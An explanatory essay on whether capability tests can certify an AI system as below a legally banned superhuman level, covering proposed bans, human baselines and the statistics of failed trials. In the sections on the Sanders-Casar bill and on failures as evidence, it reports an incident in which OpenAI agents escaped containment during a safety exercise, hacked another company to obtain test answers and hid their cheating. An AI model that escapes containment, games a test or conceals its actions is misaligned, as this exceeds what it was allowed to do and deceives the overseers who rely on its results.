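# Whether capability evaluations can certify that an AI system is below superhuman level

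## What a ban on superhuman AI would need a test to show

Capability evaluations test what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as whether it can repair a faulty program or plan a laboratory experiment as well as a trained biologist. AI companies run them before releasing new models, and several governments have set up institutes that run them too. People mostly use these tests to find out how capable a system has become. Under a law that prohibits superhuman AI, someone would have to use them to decide that a particular system is not superhuman, so that its owner can lawfully go on building or selling it.

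The *superhuman line* is the level of human performance that a given rule prohibits AI systems from matching or exceeding. A *certificate* is a formal finding, based on stated evidence and at a stated confidence, that a system is below that line. The evidence needed for a certificate depends heavily on how the ban is worded, and proposed bans are worded quite differently.

### Aguirre's tiers

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes one of the more carefully specified proposals. Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He would restrict systems that combine high autonomy (they can act for long stretches without human help), high generality (they can turn to many kinds of work) and high intelligence (they do this work well). Because his concern is the combination, he counts AlphaFold,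 a program that is superb at predicting the shapes of proteins but can do nothing else, as "narrow" AI.

The essay's fourth chapter, Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, sorts general-purpose systems into tiers:

- **Human-competitive** systems perform tasks at the average human level and sometimes above it. Aguirre's examples were OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which newer models have since left far behind.
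- **Expert-competitive** systems perform most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. Aguirre thought that OpenAI's o3, with added tools, might qualify in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.
- **Full AGI** (artificial general intelligence) performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, on its own, and picks up new ones efficiently.
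- **Superintelligence** far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms even the collective expertise of humanity.

Aguirre had no existing examples for the top two tiers and acknowledges that the scale is rough. The tiers mark points on a continuum. People differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single "human level" to compare a machine with. AI systems' abilities are also uneven, far beyond people's at rapid arithmetic but, at the time of writing, behind them at abstract reasoning. No actual person would qualify as full AGI in this sense. It is closer to the merged abilities of a large group of top experts, so a tester would first have to work out who the best human is.

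The three-part definition makes certification easier. A prohibited system must be autonomous, general and highly intelligent, so a tester only needs to show that a system lacks one of these traits. But autonomy is probably the easiest of the three to add later. A programmer can take a model that only answers questions and wrap it in software that lets it act.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

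Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, have tried to write such a line into American law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their summary of the planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that lacks such abilities but "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by bringing down or weakening the US government.

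The wording has varied. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill text released on 23 September defines the first kind as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Sanders's own description, in a post on X quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), was "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. Matching people, beating them in most domains or tasks, and being smarter than any human are three different thresholds. A system exactly as good as people at everything would be illegal under a "match" test but legal under a "beat" test.

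That difference already matters for real products. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he is right, and if AGI means roughly human performance over a wide range of work, then Astra would have been unlawful on release under the 3 September wording, though OpenAI could have disputed that under the later wording.

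An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, drew the line closer to Aguirre's. According to Congress Docket's summary, it defines artificial superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation together with superhuman cognitive performance. The two bills also differ on timing. The text of S. 2938 on congress.wiki defines deploying a system as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A rule that applies at that point gives testers a finished system to examine. Sanders and Casar would also prohibit *developing* superintelligence, so a company could break the law before there was a complete system to test, and a certificate would have to begin as a forecast of the system's abilities.

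The sponsors also treat some abilities as forerunners of superintelligence. Casar drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' first press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also listed "subverting shutdown commands" among the prohibited abilities. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign that the bill would have officials watch for. The difference matters a great deal because a warning sign leads to closer inspection, while a prohibited trait leads to court.

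In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This seems hard to deny for deception, at least. In support of the bill, Sanders and Casar cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to their assignment. According to Axios, the models also tried to hide their cheating. If the capacity to deceive humans is a prohibited trait on its own, some current systems could not be certified even if they were well below human level in every other respect.

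A person who violates the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty" (normally a term for forced dissolution). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Until the department has its staff and rules, the bill would pause work on advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before public release.

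The bill may well fail. It had no number when Roll Call covered its introduction, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who want regulation also dislike the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, backs an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Even if this bill fails, any later bill with a capability threshold would face the same testing problem.

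### How the wording sets the burden of proof

Suppose that a law divides human mental work into *n* domains, and prohibits any system that reaches the human line in at least *k* of them. A lawful system can reach the line in at most *k* − 1 domains. To certify it, a tester therefore has to show that it falls short in at least *n* − *k* + 1. With 20 domains, the wordings above come out like this:

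| The law bans a system that reaches the human line in | *k* | Domains in which a tester must show a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| all 20 domains | 20 | 1 |
| most domains (11 or more) | 11 | 10 |
| a broad range, read as 5 or more | 5 | 16 |
| any single domain | 1 | 20 |

The definition in the top row is by far the easiest for a tester to work with. If superhuman means better than people at *everything*, one clear and lasting failure is enough to show that a system is below that level. Aguirre's definition of superintelligence has this form, and his full AGI comes close to it. But a law based on this definition would allow a system that outclassed every living scientist, programmer and military planner, as long as it wrote worse poetry than the best poets. Since AI abilities are as uneven as Aguirre describes, such systems could be around for a long time. The certificate would also depend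 on a single weakness, and would stop being valid as soon as an engineer fixed it.

In the middle rows, the tester needs many failures and an agreed list of domains. Suppose a system is superhuman in mathematics but not in the performing arts. A developer who counts mathematics as one domain and splits the performing arts into eight will report a lower share of superhuman domains than a critic who does the reverse, even though both use the same test results. The phrase "domains or tasks" is harder to apply, because there is no natural list of tasks from which to work out what "most" means. "Broad range" is vaguer still, and if it is read as covering fewer domains than "most", the tester must show more failures. The regulator who writes the list would therefore decide, to a large extent, where the line falls.

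The bottom row applies when one dangerous ability is enough for a ban. Every such ability then needs its own clearance, and strength anywhere on the list sinks the application. The precursor traits take this form if the bill really prohibits each of them. (The list can be much shorter than 20, of course. What matters is that the tester cannot skip any of it.)

The clause about disempowering humanity can't be tested directly. A tester would have to divide the task into parts, such as hacking computer networks, persuading people, getting money and planning over months, and then argue that the system is too weak at a part it could not do without. In principle, one failure would again be enough to show that the system can't disempower humanity. But it is hard to say with confidence which parts are indispensable, because a system that is poor at one might hire or trick a human into doing it.

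Sanders and Casar join their two definitions with "or", so a system is lawful only if it meets neither. Showing that a system does not meet the definition that is easier to test does not reduce the evidence needed for the other.

The burden of proof also depends on the proceeding. A company that applies for approval has to persuade the department that its system is lawful, while in an American criminal trial the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was unlawful. As a result, a careful official could not certify some systems even though a prosecutor could not convict anyone for building them. The range of such systems depends on how good the tests are.

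### Why failures are weaker evidence than successes

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred programming problems, each with a hidden program that checks whether the solution works. The result is usually a single number. An *evaluation* is the whole process of finding out what a system can do, and it may use several benchmarks or none. It includes choosing the tasks, deciding what instructions, tools and time the system gets, grading the results and interpreting them.

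An *agent* is an AI model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The same model can be much more capable as an agent than as a chatbot, because it can try things, notice mistakes and correct them. A certificate therefore has to specify what it covers, since a finding about a model without tools may not hold for the same model with a browser and a week to work.

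Every row of the table requires failures, and the rows differ only in how many. A failure is much weaker evidence about a system's ability than a success. If a system proves a hard theorem and the proof is verified, the system can prove that theorem, even if it fails on a later attempt. If it does not prove the theorem, it may lack the ability, but it is also possible that the instructions were confusing, the time limit was too short, a tool crashed, or the system held back. The tester cannot distinguish these causes from the missing proof alone.

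The OpenAI incident shows the asymmetry outside the laboratory. The agents proved that they could break out and coordinate with each other by doing so. If they had stayed put through a thousand earlier exercises, that would have been some evidence that they could not escape, but well short of proof. Even a success counts as evidence only once somebody notices it, and according to the sponsors' press release, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

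Successes can also mislead. A system may have seen the problem and its solution during training, or guessed the right option on a multiple-choice question. Testers can deal with this by writing new problems and asking the system to show its working. They have no equally good remedy for misleading failures, because they can never rule out that the system would have succeeded if asked another way.

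A system's design sometimes makes it easy to show that the system cannot do a task. For example, a program that can output only legal chess moves cannot draft legislation, so there is no need to test whether it can. Certificates for narrow systems could rest on arguments like this. But the proposed bans are about general-purpose models, which take in and produce free text and computer code. A person can pose almost any intellectual task in these forms, so the models' design rules out very little.

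### Two ways to get it wrong

A regulator who issues certificates on evidence like this will make two kinds of mistakes: certifying a system that is at or above superhuman level (*false certification*) and refusing to certify one that is below it (*false refusal*).

If the legislators' fears are justified, false certification is the more serious mistake. It allows a prohibited system into use with official approval, and people may then watch it less closely. It is also hard to undo. The department could order a company to destroy its own copies, but if the company had published the model, others could already have downloaded it.

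False refusal also harms people. Casar told reporters of hopes that AI will lead to "medical breakthroughs", and a wrongly refused system might have contributed to some. Under this bill, an official who mistakes a lawful system for a superintelligence could start a process that ends with the system destroyed and its makers facing prison. Penalties that severe might make officials reluctant to call a system superhuman when they are in doubt, which would make false certification more likely.

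A regulator can reduce both kinds of error at once only by using better tests. With a given set of tests, reducing one kind means accepting more of the other. A department that refused every application would never certify a superhuman system, but it would also ban general-purpose AI altogether, which Casar said the bill would not do. Requiring systems to score below the line by some margin is a milder version of the same trade, and the size of the margin should depend on how far wrong the tests can be.

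## Finding where the best human performance lies

To show that a system is below human level, a tester needs a human score to compare it with, collected from people on a particular set of tasks. Researchers call this score a *human baseline*. Like the system's own score, it has measurement error, and it can vary widely depending on who takes the test.

Sanders and Casar refer to "human cognitive performance" without specifying whose. They could mean the average person, the typical expert, the best living expert, or the best team or institution. Aguirre's tiers in Keep the Future Human use all four as reference points, so a tester using them at least knows whom to look for.

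### One mathematics test, several human lines

FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge Fields Medalists. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a competition Epoch AI held in 2025. About forty contestants, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, worked in eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000. OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model then but long outdated now, solved five of the same problems, or 22%.

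| Possible human line | Score | Where o4-mini stood |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest team | 13% | above |
| Average team | 19% | above |
| Best team | 26% | below |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% | below |

If a regulator had set the threshold for superhuman mathematics at the average team's score, o4-mini would have exceeded it, but it would have fallen one problem short of a threshold set at the best team's score. The competition provided no baseline for the average person, who would presumably have solved almost nothing, or for experts working alone.

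These scores are also uncertain. No team had experts in all four advanced fields, so the average is probably too low. The pooled score is probably too high, because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model one. The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark (70% against 40%). When Epoch AI adjusted for that, the average team score rose to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment would give o4-mini about 37%, and it scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjustment may be unreliable. People might also have done much better with more time. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while contestants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

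So forty people on one afternoon can support a human line anywhere from 19% to 52%.

### The best of a dozen people

The best mathematician alive was probably not among the forty. Small samples usually miss the best person, and it is possible to work out by how much. Suppose that skill at a task follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that a tester picks *n* people at random. The best of them will on average be this many standard deviations above the mean:

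*E*(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at skill *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of people below *x*. The term Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) is the probability that the other *n* − 1 people all fall below *x*. We multiply by *n* because any of the *n* people could be the best.

| People tested | Average position of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that one more person beats the best |
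|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1 in 13 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1 in 1,000,001 |

The last column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If *n* + 1 people take a test in random order, each is equally likely to be the best, including the last person to take it.

If a tester recruits twelve people at random from a profession of 1,000, on average about 76 of those left out would beat the best recruit. If the law sets the line at the best living expert, using the best recruit as the baseline puts the line too low. This leads to false refusal, because a system can outscore all twelve recruits while dozens of people in the profession are still better than it. Under a law that bans systems that reach the line in most of 20 domains, these errors add up, because each low line makes it easier for a lawful system to be wrongly counted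 as reaching the line in eleven domains.

Testers can also set the baseline too high. If the law puts the line at the *typical* expert and the testers recruit prizewinners, they will certify systems that are better than most professionals.

Testers can recruit by credentials instead of at random. Suppose they pick the twelve people with the strongest credentials out of the 1,000, and credentials have a moderate correlation of 0.5 with skill at the task. By my calculation, the best of the twelve would then be about 2.7 standard deviations above the profession's mean, compared with 1.6 for the best of twelve random recruits and 3.2 for the best of all 1,000.

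Another way is to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the twelve recruits and calculate how well the best of 1,000 people would perform. But a standard deviation estimated from twelve people is typically off by about a fifth, which moves the calculated line by about 0.7 standard deviations either way. If the line is too high, the risk becomes false certification instead of false refusal. Performance may also not follow a bell curve at the extremes. If each standard deviation of skill doubles what a person can produce, the best of a dozen produces about three times as much as a typical person, and the best of a million about thirty times as much.

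A percentile is easier to measure than a maximum. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report what share of them a system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. They considered requiring systems to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Measuring a high percentile still takes a large sample. Twelve random adults have only an 11% chance of including anyone from the top 1%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 adults. The 99th percentile is also far below the best experts, since two million people exceed it in a country of 200 million adults.

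### How testers recruit and pay people

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and learn from the results, has one of the more expensive human baselines. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them $119 an hour on average, including for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. The median researcher worked 67 hours, and an attempt cost about $9,100, including computing. At least two people tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 exceeds this baseline, reaching the same scores with less than half as much computing time for its experiments.

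That doesn't make Opus 5.5 better than the best researcher alive. Twenty-four people over eight tasks is three per task on average, and a fourth researcher of the same kind would have a one in four chance of beating the best of three. Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for the model's advantage in computing time, but they calculated it with the human line held fixed, so it leaves out the luck of who signed up. The researchers also had to get used to the set-up. An automatic monitor rejected 5.6 of their proposed experiments per attempt, mostly for missing details, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5. (Rejections used up no computing time, so they may not have hurt the human scores much.)

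ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to work out both the rules and the goal. For the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each game it kept. To measure efficiency, it ranks the people who completed a level by how many moves they needed and uses a player from the middle of the ranking as the human baseline. This excludes people who did not complete the level, so the baseline is better than the average participant's performance but still well below the best player's.

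The choice of human baseline matters when someone claims that a system is superhuman. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent with "super-human" efficiency on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The agent cleared only 143 of 183 levels. On those, it typically used 77% as many moves as the human baseline, which was set by a middling performer among the people who finished.

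Many baselines come from online workers, whose effort varies. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) used 517 online workers and collected 20 attempts at each problem. It defined "human" performance as the 80th percentile because low scores often reflected a lack of effort. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the baselines of older language tests and found pay as low as $3.60 an hour. People got 18% wrong on one set of yes-or-no judgements, for which the testers had not disclosed the pay. On another test, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the number given to the AI systems.

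Declerck and colleagues also found that testers often scored people by majority vote, which sets the human baseline at a group's performance rather than an individual's. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller.

Long tasks are harder to baseline, and cost is only one reason. METR, a research group, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its figures are closer to the performance of a new hire or outside contractor than to that of a professional who knows the job. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR also plays down its data on how reliably people finish, because participants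 had little incentive to complete long tasks.

Better reporting would help regulators spot weak baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state the statistical uncertainty of the human score. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting human performance only if developers explain how they measured it. But a developer could meet both standards with a weak baseline, such as the scores of twelve poorly paid participants.

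### People who work with AI

Experts who work without AI are also getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Some testers let human participants use AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the human baseline came from 424 online workers who earned £15 an hour, spent about three minutes on each question, and could consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively.

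Letting people use the system under test when measuring the best human performance is a serious problem for a prohibition on superhuman AI. They can copy the system's answer whenever they have nothing better, so the human score rises with every new model. Testers could then falsely certify a system as below superhuman level, no matter how far it exceeded any unaided person. Banning AI tools avoids this, but testers can't easily enforce a ban on people working at home. Experts who have relied on AI for years may also be out of practice without it, which would lower the measured human level.

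As a compromise, Jaffe and Sherburn barred people from using AI to design or interpret experiments, but had both people and models direct the same AI programmer. This isolates the skill they wanted to measure. It also means that their measure of human performance is for a researcher with a particular AI assistant, and could change if the assistant improved.

A law could fix the human baseline at a date, say 1 January 2022, before chatbots came into general use. This would stop the baseline from rising along with AI, but comparisons with it can become less reliable as it ages. ForecastBench, which compares AI predictions of real events with those of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), illustrates the problem. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several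 systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, and the AI systems were answering newer questions. The institute adjusts statistically for differences in question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

A frozen baseline also keeps any flaws in how it was measured. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without teams, with about eight people per question, while the company's own projects typically use 16 or more. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in a higher human baseline, but its *Not So Fast* also cites experimental evidence that teams consistently beat individuals.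 The published score of a frozen baseline can also change. *The copier line* found that the superforecasters' underlying score stayed the same over four months, but their index fell by 4.7 points because the scale changed.

I think a fixed date works only for tasks on which enough people took a test before that date, under known conditions.

For any other task, a regulator would have to recruit people today, keep them away from AI, and assume they perform as well as their predecessors did. It is more practical to test large numbers of unaided experts now, under supervision and on secret tasks, and to reserve some of those tasks for future systems.

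## How much a finite number of failed attempts can prove

Suppose a regulator has decided what counts as human level for some ability. Testers then have to show that a system falls short of it, and most of their evidence will be failed attempts. The standard statistical method is to assume that the system does have the ability, calculate how likely such poor results would be in that case, and reject the assumption if they would be very unlikely.

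Let *p* be the system's true success rate, meaning the share of tries it would complete in unlimited attempts. Let *p*₀ be the lowest success rate that counts as having the ability under the rule. To certify that the system lacks the ability, testers must reject the hypothesis that *p* is at or above *p*₀. If that hypothesis is true, rejecting it is a false certification, and testing at 95% confidence limits the chance of this to at most 5%. The test is one-sided because a regulator only needs to know whether *p* is below *p*₀, not how far below.

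The right *p*₀ depends on the ability. For designing a biological weapon, one success in a thousand attempts might be too many. For a mathematics test, *p*₀ could be the score of the best human team, which was 26% in Epoch AI's competition.

### The bound from zero successes

If attempts are independent, a system with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that the tester can't yet reject at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

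(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still open at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

If a system fails all *n* attempts, and *n* is more than a few dozen, the highest success rate that can't be ruled out with 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many failures. Running that many attempts is manageable for short questions that a computer can grade, but much harder for long tasks. TasteVal, for example, has eight tasks. A system that tried each of them once and failed them all could still have a success rate as high as 31%.

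The usual error bars are uninformative when every attempt fails. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of a pass rate *s* on *n* questions, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The formula works well for middling scores on large tests, but with no successes it equals zero, which would wrongly imply that sixty failures prove the system can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

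The 95% means that the test rejects a system with a success rate of 1% or more at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that a certified system has a 95% chance of being lawful. Suppose 90% of the systems submitted have a success rate of exactly 1% and the rest never succeed. The 299-trial test passes about 5% of the systems that can succeed and all of those that can't, so about 31% of its certificates are false.

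A system with a success rate just under 1% can still succeed if it gets enough attempts. At a rate of 1%, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. If the user can easily recognise a success, such as a program that breaks into a network, they can keep running the system until it produces one.

### The cost in false refusals

A test that allows no successes can easily fail a system that is well below the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and a system's true success rate is 0.2%, the system has a 45% chance (1 − 0.998^299) of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and being wrongly refused certification. The test's *power* against a true rate of 0.2% is therefore only 55%.

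The remedy is to tolerate a few successes and run more trials. Each test below keeps the chance of certifying a system at 1% or above to 5%:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of refusing a system with a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45% |
| 1 | 473 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 13% |
| 3 | 773 | 7% |

If the threshold is a human score, such as the best FrontierMath team's 26%, ten straight failures would be enough to show that a system is below it. But a system that scores close to the threshold is unlikely to fail ten times in a row. If its true success rate is 22%, a tester needs roughly 700 problems for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 26%, and FrontierMath has 300. That calculation treats the human score as exact, and comparing two measured scores takes more data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example in which one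 AI model produces harmful output half as often as another (0.5% against 1%). Testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Published findings that claimed too much

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats the problem as the same one-sided test. It derives exact versions of the test for any number of successes, along with power curves, which give the chance of passing at each true rate. Applying these tools to published data, the paper finds that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a dangerous capability were underpowered, meaning they had too few trials to support that finding at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

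Kaur reaches a similar result for eight public test suites, most of which measure whether a model will produce harmful output. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a misbehavior rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts has a 73% chance of completing all 313 prompts in one suite, StrongREJECT, without misbehaving. Developers' reports often omit the figures needed for this calculation. In nine public documents, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

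*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

A 2024 case shows how much a negative finding can depend on assumptions. Phuong and colleagues tested whether two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, could carry out a task called "Implement paper". They divided the task into four milestones and ran each model ten times on each milestone, starting from a prepared state. Both models failed every time. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% at any one milestone, but a model has to pass all four to complete the task, and Phuong and colleagues estimated the chance of that at less than 1 in 2,700.

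In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts a model can be allowed while keeping 97.5% confidence that its chance of ever finishing is at most 1%. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the limit is 185 if each failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps every milestone it has passed. An agent that saves its files as it works is closer to the second case.

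Both figures depend on the assumptions that the model has no other route to the goal and that it does no better from states it reaches itself than from prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite evidence that milestone-based estimates can understate how often a model finishes the whole task.

### Stopping early, and trying again

Testers naturally look at results as they come in, and this can invalidate a statistical guarantee. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) points out that ordinary error rates hold only for a sample size chosen in advance. If a developer restarts the count after every success and stops at 299 failures in a row, a system with a true success rate of 1% will eventually pass, after about 1,900 trials on average. Resubmission has the same effect. A borderline system with a 5% chance of passing each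 time has a better than even chance of being certified by the fourteenth try.

Sequential tests let testers check the results as often as they like. The classic example is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The tester picks a threshold success rate, say 1%, and a rate clearly below it, say 0.2%, then tracks how many times more likely the results are under the lower rate than under the threshold. Each failed attempt multiplies this ratio by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each success multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the tester certifies only when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of ever certifying a system whose true success rate is at or above 1% is at most 5%.

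A system that never succeeds reaches that point after 373 trials, and each success along the way adds about 200 to the number of failures required. The fixed test that allows two successes always takes 628 trials. In practice the tester also sets a lower limit at which to stop and refuse certification, so testing a system that succeeds half the time ends after a few trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their SPRT gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

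Those savings are relative to fixed tests that tolerate some successes, and they don't bring the requirement below 299 failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a lower bound which implies that, for a single-step task, no valid procedure can rule out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence with fewer than about 298 failures on average, however it chooses when to stop.

Similar tools exist for other kinds of testing. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies sequential methods to comparing and ranking models. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for ending a search for unsafe behaviour once the chance of encountering a new kind of failure is low enough. The rule applies only to inputs like those the testers sample.

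### When many tests need a correction

A ban that covers 20 domains needs many tests, and each test adds another chance of error. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Whether a certificate needs this correction depends on how the law combines the domains.

If the law bans a system that reaches the threshold in *any* domain, the tester has to show a shortfall in all 20. A prohibited system can then be certified only if it passes the test for a domain in which it reaches the threshold. Because that happens at most 5% of the time, no correction for multiple tests is necessary.

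If the law bans only a system that reaches the line in *all* 20 domains, one shortfall anywhere is enough for a certificate. A prohibited system now has 20 chances to be unlucky, and with independent tests at 95% confidence it has a 64% chance of falling short somewhere. For a law that bans systems at the line in at least *k* domains, dividing the 5% by *k* is enough. The table assumes a threshold of 1% in every domain, no tolerated successes, and a system that sits exactly at the threshold in *k* domains and never succeeds in the others:

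| The law bans a system that reaches the line in | Chance of false certification without a correction | Failures needed per domain with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| all 20 domains | 64% | 597 |
| 11 or more | 43% | 537 |
| 5 or more | 23% | 459 |
| any single domain | 5% | 299 |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide Bonferroni corrections and a less strict method from the statistician John Simes, which ranks the tests by strength of evidence and sets a lower bar for the weaker results. Simes's method supports only the claim that a system falls short *somewhere*, so it suits the top row of the table. It also requires that the tests be independent or depend on each other in certain benign ways.

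A tester can also avoid the correction by choosing domains in advance. Under a "most domains" law, a prohibited system is below the line in at most 9 of the 20. If the tester names ten domains before seeing any results and requires a shortfall in every one, at least one of the ten must be a domain where a prohibited system is not below the line. However, the tester would also have to refuse a lawful system that happened to be strong in one of the named domains.

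False refusals also become more likely when a system has to pass every test. A system with a true rate of 0.2% in all 20 domains is lawful under every row of the table, but its chance of passing twenty 299-trial tests is about six in a million. Even with the 773-trial version, its chance is only 23%. Lawful systems therefore most need longer tests under the wording that needs no correction for false certification.

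Corrections for multiple testing work only if they count every test run. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to every comparison, not just those a user might want to report. A regulator would need the same rule for applicants. Otherwise, a developer could test a system under five set-ups and submit only the results from the one with the fewest successes.

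### When attempts are not independent

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that, once the success rate is known, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of the next. This is often false in real tests, because many questions refer to the same passage, use the same template or need the same trick, and a system that fails one of them is likely to fail the rest.

Miller measured the effect on tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that treats questions as independent. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the test was as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. The correct error was 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages,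 and 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

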